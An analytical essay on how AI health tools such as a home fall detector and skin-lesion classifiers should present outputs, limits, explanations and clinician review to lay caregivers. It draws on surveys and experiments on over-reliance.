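Stating a specific limit can help a caregiver judge how reliable an alarm is in a particular situation, rather than only on average. Suppose the mother in the fall-detector example has visitors on 100 of the 1,000 days, and two-thirds of the false alarms happen on those days because the sensors confuse two people's movements. Suppose also that falls are equally common on days with and without visitors.

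| | 100 days with visitors | 900 days without | All 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 0.95 | 8.55 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 33 | 16.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3% | 34% | 16% |

If the daughter knows about the problem with visitors, she can put the chance that an alarm is real at 3% when her mother has company and 34% on other days, instead of 16% every time. Her threshold for driving over was just under 5%, so she would ring first when her mother has company and set off right away on other days. A vague sentence such as "accuracy may vary" would not have changed either decision.

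The most difficult objection is that developers may not know a system's limits themselves. The National Commission also consulted 117 participants from 31 healthcare organisations and professional networks, who said it is hard to record incidents and near misses and to track a system's performance over time. Companies told the Commission that the same system can carry different risks depending on local data, working practices and patients. A manufacturer that measured a 5% miss rate in its trials can't be sure the rate will be the same in this flat, or after the next software update.

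However, developers do know whom they tested. They can truthfully say "We have not tested this in homes with a dog" even if nobody knows how a dog affects the error rate. They can also date the statement and revise it as reports come in.

The Commission's proposals could make this easier. The UK government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares one of them to a learner driver's L-plates. New models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they had been shown to work well in real use. A capability statement could include the stage a model has reached.

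Publishing a system's limits may also shift blame. Companies at the Commission's discussions worried that health professionals could become "liability sinks", held responsible for errors that the system helped to cause. The same could happen to a caregiver. If the manufacturer has warned that the detector misses some falls, a daughter who stops her evening calls may seem at fault when it misses one. A fair statement should therefore include the manufacturer's responsibilities as well as hers.

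### Five lines for the fall detector

With invented details, and the error rates from the fall-detector example, the statement might read:

> This detector reports possible falls in the living room, bedroom and hall. It does not predict falls or check for injuries. It cannot detect falls in the bathroom or outdoors, and it sometimes misses slow slides from a chair or bed. We tested it with 400 people over 75 who lived alone, none of whom had a dog. It misses about 5% of falls in the rooms it covers. For people who fall about as often as your mother, 84% of alarms are false. False alarms are more common when she has visitors. Nobody checks an alarm before it reaches you. You can report any mistake in the app, and our safety team will investigate and reply.

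The daughter should be cautious about the fourth line because of the third. Her mother's dog may set off extra alarms when it jumps off the sofa, and more than 84% of alarms could then be false. She can write down the first few alarms and what caused them.

The two percentages in the fourth line are easy to confuse. Before using this wording, the designers should ask caregivers how many of 100 falls the detector would miss and how many of 100 alarms would be real. If many caregivers mix the two up, the designers should put the rates on separate lines or show them in a picture.

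The fifth line describes a limitation that better wording can't fix. If the daughter wants a clinically trained person to look at an alarm before she does, somebody has to employ one.

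## The case for having a clinician interpret the output

A daughter who is given only a number, a reason or a list of limits still has to work out alone what an alert means for her mother. A nurse who looked at the alert with her could ask about the new tablet, tell her what to do next and notice if she was starting to panic.

Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, give an example of a misread score that a clinician could quickly correct. They interviewed 18 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth, eight health professionals and a group of AI developers about a tool that predicts postpartum depression. One patient imagined getting a score of 100, thinking she had passed, and then wondering why the doctor wanted to talk to her and why child protection staff were coming to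 take her child. A doctor in the room could explain that a high score means high risk and tell her who else would see it.

### What a clinician can add

Clinicians can notice when the data behind a score is wrong. One professional told Benda and colleagues that hospitals are too busy to keep patients' charts up to date, so some predictions would make people ask where they came from. A relative might spot an old address in the record, but probably not a missing diagnosis.

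Clinicians may also know where a model is likely to fail. Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, studied reactions to a planned calculator that would predict survival and complications for people with advanced heart failure who are considering an implanted heart pump. Clinicians, patients and caregivers would use its predictions to decide together. Physicians pointed out that a model trained on outdated pumps would be less accurate for current ones, and that results also depend on the hospital and the surgical team. A wife who reads "80% chance of surviving the first year" has no reason to consider these factors, but her husband's surgeon knows which pump the hospital uses.

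A clinician can also check whether a caregiver has understood an explanation. In the Dutch stroke focus groups, professionals had noticed that patients always say they understand. A nurse can ask a relative to repeat the main point in her own words, and explain it again if she gets it wrong.

The last part of the argument is about responsibility. Most of the patients Benda and colleagues interviewed said little about formal governance, but they wanted to know who would help them if a prediction was wrong or distressing. A caregiver who gets an output without a clinician to interpret it has nobody to ask, and may blame herself for whatever follows.

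Involving a clinician doesn't settle who is accountable. The developers and professionals mostly thought no single person or organisation could be, while patients expected their health professional or health system to be accountable. If a hospital wants a nurse to answer for a score, it has to give her that job explicitly, along with the authority to overrule the score.

### Who sees the output first

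"A clinician interprets the output" can mean three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician sees it first | Someone can catch a doubtful output before it frightens anyone | The caregiver has to wait, and may never hear about it |
| Both see it together | The caregiver can ask questions immediately | It needs an appointment, and she has no time to think beforehand |
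| The caregiver sees it at once, with a route to a person | She can act or prepare questions without delay | She may misread it before she reaches anyone |

Patients disagreed about how they would want to receive the result. One thought people should come to the hospital and sit down with someone who would take them through the chart and the risk factors. Another preferred to see the result first in the patient portal (the hospital's website for patients), because at the doctor's office "you don't really have time to contemplate things". A hospital could offer both by releasing the result with an appointment already booked and letting each patient choose whether to read it before the appointment.

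Benda and colleagues note that the 21st Century Cures Act requires organisations in the United States to give patients their electronic health information without delay, so a patient may see a prediction before anyone has discussed it with them. A relative who helps with the patient's online record could see it too. A hospital may therefore be unable to insist that a clinician explain the prediction first.

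The patient also has a say in what the caregiver sees. Some patients wanted to be able to share predictions with a chosen care partner, but one said, "I think it's better if I see it just by myself". A joint appointment lets the clinician ask the patient beforehand what to share, but an automatic message to the family does not.

Clinicians who see every output first might also hold back too much. Most patients and caregivers in the stroke focus groups did not want professionals to withhold bad results. The best arrangement probably depends on how soon someone has to act. A ten-year stroke risk can wait a week for an appointment, but a caregiver needs to know about a possible fall sooner.

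### Comfort with AI when a clinician has the final say

Public opinion gives this view some support. A Gallup poll published in November 2026 found that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

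Gallup surveyed more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians, according to *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same poll. Nearly half of the adults said a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable, and it mattered more to them than privacy, safety or cost. Trust in AI to choose drugs or read scans fell sharply when no clinician was involved. Only about a third of the clinicians thought patients would be comfortable with AI making clinical decisions. Clinicians who underestimate their patients' comfort with AI may keep outputs from families who would have wanted them.

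*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports less comfort with AI than Gallup found. In this Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. The likeliest reason for the difference is that Gallup's figure of over half assumes a clinician who can overrule the AI. Pew's respondents also largely wanted human oversight, so the two polls agree on that point. At least eight in ten wanted to be told when AI was used for things like explaining lab results, and a doctor who passes on an AI's interpretation as her own would go against that wish.

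Both polls surveyed the general public, and neither reported caregivers separately. They also measured comfort, but *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, a proposed framework for overseeing language models, argues that it matters more whether trust is justified. People might feel equally comfortable with a doctor who checks every output carefully and one who approves them all without looking.

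### When the summary is about the caregiver

A clinician can relate an output to life at home only if someone tells her what happens there, and AI may soon provide some of that information. *CAREMIRROR* (Shi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who cared for a relative with dementia. The caregivers tried a prototype that asks about their own mood and wellbeing, offers a chatbot and could pass information to the relative's clinical team.

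The caregivers liked the idea of clinicians knowing how they were coping, as long as it led to real follow-up. But they worried about AI interpreting their experiences or communicating them to clinicians without enough human oversight. They wanted AI to help them express themselves, not to replace their own account or the clinician's judgement. They also wanted to control which information entered clinical care, and automatic sharing could make them less candid.

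The fear is reasonable, given how the 81-year-old woman felt about the summary that called her "mostly sedentary". A caregiver who writes "I could scream some nights" may be venting, and a summary that turned this into "reports severe distress at night" could change how a clinician sees the whole family. If the clinician then used that summary to interpret a risk score, the error would affect how they read the score, and the caregiver might never find out why they read it that way. Letting the caregiver read and correct the summary before it is shared would remove much of this danger.

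The study is small, and because it concerns caregivers' own wellbeing, it is not direct evidence about fall alerts or risk scores. The participants also tried a prototype in interviews and did not send real information to a clinic.

### Clinicians can misread scores too

Clinicians are not automatically trained to read AI scores. In the mock-up shown to patients and professionals, the tool recommended a mental health referral when the risk was above 30%. One professional imagined being a nurse who saw a score of 32% and asked, "But what do I do with this information?" The nurse might call the obstetrician, a social worker or the psychiatry team. Benda and colleagues report that most patients wanted their health professionals to deliver the results, but most professionals did not feel qualified to do so.

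Doctors can also base their confidence in a model on the wrong statistic. Some physicians in the heart-pump interviews judged a model by its "area under the curve", which measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. A model that reported double every patient's true risk, 20% instead of 10% and 60% instead of 30%, would rank patients the same way as an accurate model and get the same score, but the percentages a doctor read out to families would be far too high.

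General experience with AI may not help physicians much in interpreting risk scores. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI at work, but mostly for documentation and summaries.

The best reply is that it is easier to train a few nurses on one system than to train every family that uses it. The nurses would also learn from experience much faster, because a service covering 1,000 homes like the mother's would receive about 59 alarms a day, as many as the daughter receives in nearly three years. If someone records how each alarm turned out, the nurses can soon learn that alarms from homes with visitors are usually false. Without that record, they would only become more confident. It may also help if they form their own view of a case before looking at the score.

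### No time, no clinician, and a chatbot on the phone

Lack of time is harder to solve than lack of training. One professional asked Benda and colleagues who would get the alert, what would happen next and "how much time are you spending to explain it?" The researchers recommend protected time for these conversations, which must be funded. Home alerts make this harder because people also fall at night and at weekends, when their usual doctor is not working.

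*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes matching oversight to clinical risk, with a quick review for low-risk drafts and a formal audit for high-risk claims. A clinic could let software send a routine "no change this week" message and save its nurses' time for a sudden rise in risk.

Many people don't wait for a clinician. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that a quarter of US adults have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information, and about 14 million adults said they had skipped a visit to a health professional after using one. Cost is part of the reason. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Advice to ask a doctor is of little help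 to these people.

Nearly half of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. That position is hard to maintain when patients see a result on their phones before the doctor calls. A relative who expects the doctor to disapprove may not mention what the chatbot told her.

Defenders of clinician interpretation can answer that most of these people use chatbots alongside their doctors, since more than half of recent users had done so before or after a visit. In a survey for Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, 56% of clinicians said that they review the AI information patients bring and explain how it compares with medical evidence. That figure may be flattering, because the clinicians were describing their own behavior and Wolters Kluwer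 sells reference tools to clinicians. Still, having the caregiver ask a chatbot first and a clinician correct it later is a workable fourth arrangement, except for the millions who never make the visit.

### Trust in the doctor and trust in the tool

If a clinician's endorsement makes people trust an output, they may trust it even when nobody has judged the tool. One patient told Benda and colleagues that if a prediction was in her patient portal, "I'm thinking that it's accurate for me". Publishing a score there doesn't mean anyone has checked it, but she would take it as a recommendation. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of studies of public opinion, notes that it is often unclear whom or what the public trusts. Someone who says "I trust this score" may mean that they trust the model, the hospital or their clinician.

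In the heart-pump interviews, patients said they would be more likely to trust the calculator if their clinical team endorsed it, but they talked far more about whether it was accurate and whether its data was relevant to them. One patient who had been given wrong information before said, "I listen and I make up my own decisions". Kostick-Quenet and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that patients will blindly trust a tool because their clinicians endorse it.

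That conclusion rests on what 18 patients said about a calculator still in early development. All but one already had a pump, so they were not facing the decision the calculator was meant to inform. People may be less sceptical when a surgeon they like is waiting for an answer. The calculator was also partly intended for caregivers, but the researchers interviewed only two and left them out of the analysis because two were too few to support confident conclusions.

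Clinicians can make their endorsement more informative by withholding it when they doubt an output. If a doctor approves every output, a relative who follows her will trust the wrong ones as much as the right ones. The relative learns much more from a doctor who sometimes says, "I think this score is too high for your father, because it doesn't count the treatment he started last week." The doctor's corrections have to be right reasonably often, and hospitals could check this by comparing them with what later happened to the patients.

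### The fall alert with a nurse on call

A fall alert suits the third arrangement, in which the caregiver sees the output at once and can reach a person. If the nurse had to review every alarm before the daughter heard about it, a busy afternoon at the call centre could leave her mother on the floor for longer. The daughter's phone might show:

> **Possible fall: living room, 3.10 pm today**
>
> A nurse is speaking to your mother through the detector's loudspeaker and will ring you by 3.15 pm. If you hear nothing by then, please check on her yourself. Tap here to reach the nurse now.

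The benefit comes from what the nurse finds out. If she only looked at the detector's output, the chance of a real fall would still be 16%. Suppose instead that the mother answers the loudspeaker nine times out of ten when nothing is wrong, but only two times out of ten after a fall. Over 1,000 days, the alarms would divide like this:

| | Real falls | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
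| All alarms | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Mother answers | 1.9 | 44.6 | 4% |
| No answer | 7.6 | 4.9 | 61% |

When the mother answers, she can usually say whether she has fallen, so the nurse can resolve most of those alarms immediately. About five false alarms would still need a visit, instead of about 50, and the daughter would waste less than 7 hours driving instead of 66.

The daughter could get much of this benefit by using the loudspeaker herself. A nurse is more useful when the daughter is in a meeting or on a plane, and when the mother says she is "fine" after hitting her head. The nurse can ask whether the mother takes blood thinners, which make bleeding in the skull more likely, and decide whether she needs an ambulance.

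For 1,000 homes, 59 calls a day at five minutes each would take nearly five hours of nursing time, and the service would also have to pay for someone to be available all night. If it can't afford the night shift, the 3 am alert to the daughter should include a notice that no nurse is on duty, the 16%, the sensor readings and the neighbour's number.

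## Do explanations help lay users tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Suppose the daughter's fall detector starts giving reasons with every alarm, and she begins to act on more alarms. The reasons may help her recognise real falls, or they may make every alarm more convincing, including the false ones. Her overall response rate would rise either way, so researchers have to count separately how often people follow right outputs and how often they follow wrong ones.

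Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this with photographs of moles. Columbia DBMI's article on the "persuasively misinformed patient" is based on their experiment. They posted the paper as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

### Twelve photographs, two wrong diagnoses

Xu and colleagues recruited 623 people without medical training, with an average age of 33. After a short tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, each person judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma or harmless. An image-recognition model had diagnosed the same photographs, and the researchers chose them so that everyone saw ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones, which is close to the model's usual accuracy.

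Each person saw the AI's output in one of four displays, chosen at random:

- a label and a confidence score with no explanation (the "bare display")
- a heat map of the areas that counted most towards the diagnosis
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a few written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

Some people judged each mole without AI help, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. Others saw the output from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. In the first group, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% after people saw the output. The table shows the change in percentage points.

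| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare display | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every display helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, and written reasons had the largest effect in both cases. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures (13.4, 21.1 and 14.6) for the journal version.

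The 2.9-point overall advantage of written reasons over the bare display could be due to chance (*P* = .10). But with written reasons, people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right. The gap between the "right" and "wrong" columns is 34.5 points for written reasons and 23.2 for the bare display, and that 11.3-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = .03).

### How accurate the AI has to be

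Since ten of the 12 diagnoses were right, the gains outweighed the losses:

- Written reasons: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = about 7.7 points
- Bare display: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12 = about 4.7 points

The losses would matter more with a less accurate AI. If *p* is the share of diagnoses that are right, written reasons change accuracy by 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points, and the bare display changes it by 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*). Written reasons therefore lead to higher accuracy than the bare display when 4.8*p* is greater than 6.5(1 − *p*), or when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

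| Share of AI diagnoses that are right | Written reasons | Bare display |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| 83% (the experiment) | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

At 58%, people would do slightly worse with either display than with no AI. Written reasons start to help at about 61%, and the bare display at about 63%.

This calculation assumes that each right or wrong diagnosis has the same effect whatever the AI's accuracy, which may not be true. People who keep noticing an AI's obvious mistakes will probably stop relying on it, so the figures are more believable near 83% than at 50%.

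It also treats all errors as equally bad. In the experiment, nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. For melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI made people less likely to mistake harmless moles for cancer, but on average it did not help them find cancers. A wife worried about a mole on her husband's back would care much more about missing a cancer than about a false alarm.

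The break-even point can shift a long way when one mistake is much worse than the other. The daughter thinks ignoring a real fall would be 20 times as bad as a wasted trip. If the mole figures carried over to falls, which nobody has tested, her break-even point would drop from 58% to about 6%. Only 16% of her alarms are real, but that would be enough for written reasons to serve her better than a bare alert. She would gain from being persuaded to make more trips, even though most of them would be wasted. She would do better still by checking every alarm, which she could do without being given reasons.

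### More agreement with right and wrong answers alike

The AI alone was right on 83.3% of the photographs, while participants averaged 75.8% with its help, so the average participant would have done better by copying it every time. People therefore relied on the AI too little overall, though they also accepted some of its wrong answers.

When people under-rely on a fairly accurate system, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their scores. The gain from written reasons therefore doesn't show that the reasons were informative, since a confident tone might have had the same effect. To find out whether people got better at judging the AI, we have to look separately at the cases where it was right and the cases where it was wrong.

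Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong must have switched to the AI's answer. With written reasons, agreement with the AI therefore rose by 13.4 points when it was right and 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the bare display, agreement rose by 8.6 and 14.6 points, respectively. Discrimination, measured here by people's answers rather than their trust, fell by 7.7 points with written reasons and 6.0 points with the bare display.

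That comparison is a little harsh, because people probably already agreed with most of the right answers before they saw the AI's, so fewer could switch to them. Still, if the reasons had exposed mistakes, people should have followed wrong answers less often than they did with the bare display. Instead, people who saw reasons followed wrong answers more often, although the difference on wrong answers alone could be chance (*P* = .11).

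When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right if they saw written reasons than if they saw the other displays.

### Poor reasons that still convince

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy by about 9 points more than sets of similar photographs did, and by over 11 points more than heat maps. This may be because a weak paragraph can still read well, whereas a heat map that highlights the wrong area doesn't help.

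MIT's news report on the experiment, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), states that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint supports only a weaker claim, because its tests compare poor text with poor images rather than with good text. Good text did not protect against errors, however. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was highly rated, accuracy fell by 12 points more with written reasons than with heat maps.

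One example suggests why. The AI diagnosed an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry was one of the warning signs in the tutorial. A participant could look at the photograph, see that the halves didn't match and feel that she had checked the diagnosis. But she couldn't judge how often harmless moles look like that. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely mentioned a sign that was absent, and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

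Defenders of explanation can reasonably reply that this experiment did not test the AI's real reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person using only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no access to how the other model reached its diagnosis, so its text was plausible but not faithful to that model's reasoning. The prompt also left no room for doubt or contrary signs, and Xu and colleagues accept that it may have produced a confident tone.

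The results for the other displays weaken this reply. The heat maps came from the model that made the diagnosis, yet people who saw them resisted its errors no better than people who saw the bare display. However, a heat map shows only where the model found something, so a lay person has to guess what it found.

The similar photographs had a different weakness. All three always showed the condition the AI had diagnosed, so a wrong diagnosis of melanoma appeared beside three real melanomas. Xu and colleagues suggest similar photographs for the public because they encourage people to compare. A fairer display would put the most similar melanoma next to the most similar harmless mole.

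### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also recommend that people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Otherwise, they may anchor on the AI's suggestion and look for signs that fit it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the press coverage implies. People who judged first and people who saw the AI first were almost equally accurate, differing by half a point (*P* = .65). Seeing the AI first raised the share of "deferential" participants by 8.4 points on average, but the increase was not statistically significant for any display after adjustment for differences between participants. Columbia DBMI's article nevertheless describes the effect as visible in lay people and even in physicians.

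The measure of deference is also crude. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were wrong both times the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and answered by tossing a coin would meet that definition a quarter of the time.

The same problem affects another finding. Before seeing the AI's output, deferential participants got 65.8% of the photographs right, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers suggest this could mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But people who are bad at judging moles are more likely to get those two photographs wrong with or without the AI.

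A mole app can easily let users judge first by asking what they think before it shows its answer. This is harder with a fall alert, because the daughter has nothing to judge until the alert arrives. The app could ask, "What is your mother usually doing at this time?" before it shows the reasons. That might remind her of the afternoon nap, but it would also take a few seconds that matter if the fall is real.

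### Physicians

Xu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years' experience. Wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed these physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. In Zewe's report, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

That account is plausible, but the two results are not directly comparable because the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name up to three possible conditions for each photograph, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but her score stays the same.

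A better comparison is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. After adjustment for experience and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians. This supports the idea that expertise helps, though it relies on the same crude measure.

Physicians gained less from written reasons than from the bare display (17.7 points against 25.8), but that difference could be due to chance. The reasons do seem to have helped physicians judge their own accuracy, since their confidence matched it better than it did without AI.

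Other clinicians have done better with explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists. Those who received step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who received little more than a diagnosis. However, the step-by-step answers were also more often right (80% against 75%). The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases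 where every format was equally right or wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning also did not make the radiologists much better at rejecting bad advice. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw the diagnosis alone. The worst format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think a list may look complete and discourage people from considering anything else. Designers should therefore test whether a fall alert that offered "a fall, a nap or a dropped object" would make people more careful, rather than assume it would.

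Expertise does not reliably protect users from wrong outputs, either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing the cause of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. A nurse who interprets an alert for the daughter could be misled by the same explanations that would mislead the daughter.

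### Other experiments with the public

Giving reasons doesn't always increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), online participants judged factual claims with an AI's help. The explanations identified relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict or affected its certainty. People who read these explanations followed wrong verdicts no more often than people given none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to cover the same experiment, quotes a participant who could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations.

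The explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI's right or wrong verdicts. This included explanations of the AI's uncertainty, which the researchers had expected to be particularly useful.

In another recent experiment, explanations did make people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but the researchers describe the effect as people agreeing more with the AI whether or not it was right.

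The researchers also had the AI assess each car twice, once from photographs and once from its specifications. People followed the combined advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Caregivers could likewise place too much trust in a fall alert that shows the floor sensor and the microphone agreeing, if the two also agree whenever someone drops a saucepan.

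Mishra and colleagues' summary of earlier research is mostly discouraging. A meta-analysis found that AI help improved people's performance, but that explanations added nothing beyond the prediction itself. A more hopeful result was that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Mishra and colleagues also suggest that the key factor is whether people can verify a claim independently.

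That would explain much of the pattern. In the fact-checking experiment, people could compare the explanation with the evidence it cited. In the mole experiment, they could see the asymmetry but couldn't know how much weight to give it. The used-car experiment fits less well, since most people know something about cars.

### What caregivers might do differently

None of the lay experiments recruited caregivers, and the mole experiment tested reasons in a setting where they were least likely to help. Participants saw photographs of strangers, so they had no personal knowledge to check the reasons against, as the daughter did when she knew about her mother's naps and the loose picture on the wall.

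The result could be better or worse when a relative's health is at stake. A frightened daughter might check every detail, or she might seize on whichever explanation suggests that her mother is fine. She could also do more than choose between "melanoma" and "harmless". Most people with a worrying mole can show it to a doctor, and an explanation that led more of them to do so would help even if they couldn't judge the explanation.

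Language models released since Xu and colleagues ran the lay experiment in spring 2024 make fewer mistakes than GPT-4V, which strengthens the case for giving reasons. But they also write better, and nobody has shown that caregivers would find their wrong explanations easier to reject.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment should test caregivers on alerts about their own relatives. Researchers could interview each caregiver about the relative's normal day, then take sensor recordings of known falls and false alarms and change the times and rooms to match. Each caregiver would respond to 20 alerts, ten right and ten wrong, because two wrong outputs per person, as in the mole experiment, are too few to measure how well someone tells right from wrong. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that half the alerts are false, since real detectors may have a very different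 rate.

All caregivers would see the same time, place and confidence score for each alert. One group would get nothing else, and a second would also get the detector's real reasons, which the developers had checked by removing inputs and rerunning the detector. A third would also get plausible reasons, but from a language model given only the alert and the room. For each alert, caregivers would rate their trust from 0 to 1 and choose whether to ignore it, phone, send a neighbour or drive over.

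The two sides of the dispute predict different results. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| | Trust in right alerts | Trust in wrong alerts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Reasons, if they inform | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Reasons, if they only persuade | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

If discrimination varies between caregivers with a standard deviation of 0.3, a study with about 140 caregivers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. Three groups would require about 420 caregivers, fewer than the 623 lay people who looked at moles.

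Half of the false alarms should clash with something the caregiver told the interviewers, such as a regular nap or a Tuesday visitor. She should have no grounds to doubt the other half. If the argument for giving reasons is right, the real reasons will lower her trust in the false alarms she has grounds to doubt and have little effect on her trust in the rest. If the made-up reasons raise her trust as much as the real ones, and neither kind helps her spot more false alarms, the designers should leave reasons out of the alert.

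## Do disclosed limits or experience bring trust into line with accuracy?

The daughter can learn how reliable her fall detector is from the manufacturer's five-line capability statement, or by living with the detector and seeing how often it is right. Supporters of disclosure point out that she needs the information before the first alarm, while supporters of experience doubt that a statement she read once will affect how she reacts when the phone rings.

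Ventura and colleagues varied both disclosed limits and experience in their skin-lesion experiment. They recruited members of the public, not caregivers, but the experiment is one of the few direct tests with lay users.

### Fifteen skin lesions and five introductions

The 418 participants had an average age of 46, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw 15 skin lesions, one at a time. The screen showed a photograph, a melanoma score and a reliability score from 0 to 100, and a heat map. For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Those who estimated accuracy best earned a small bonus, which did not depend on their trust ratings.

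Before the task, each person saw one of five introductions, chosen at random.

| Introduction | Examples shown |
|---|---|
| Low information | None |
| Positive examples | Two predictions made with high confidence |
| Negative examples | Two predictions made with low confidence |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitation | One of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a lot |

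Each person also received one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set included right and wrong predictions for both melanomas and harmless moles, and some cases where the scores on the screen conflicted.

### A melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11

The model is a neural network that processes a photograph in a series of layers, each of which turns the photograph into a list of numbers. To calculate the reliability score, the software finds the training photographs with the most similar numbers at each layer and checks how consistent their diagnoses are from layer to layer. A prediction of melanoma gets a high score if the closest matches are melanomas at every layer, and a low score if they are melanomas at one layer and harmless moles at the next.

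In the case that scored 98 for melanoma and 11 for reliability, the model's output pointed strongly to melanoma, but the training photographs gave it little consistent support. The 11 means that the 98 should carry less weight than usual, not that the prediction had an 11% chance of being right. The heat map made the weak support harder to notice, because it overlapped by 90% with an outline drawn by experts. A participant looking for agreement would have found two reassuring signs, the 98 and the overlap, and one warning, the 11.

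### What the introductions changed

People who saw the limitation introduction trusted individual predictions more than people in the low-information group (0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is surprising, because showing that the model is easily disrupted might be expected to lower trust. But the full-disclosure group, which saw the same kinds of examples without that demonstration, averaged about 0.71 and did not differ significantly from the limitation group. The extra trust may therefore have come from receiving more information of any kind.

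The limitation group also scored higher on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. That difference shrank and could be due to chance after the analysis adjusted for factors such as how readily people trusted AI beforehand. Whether the examples were positive or negative made no difference.

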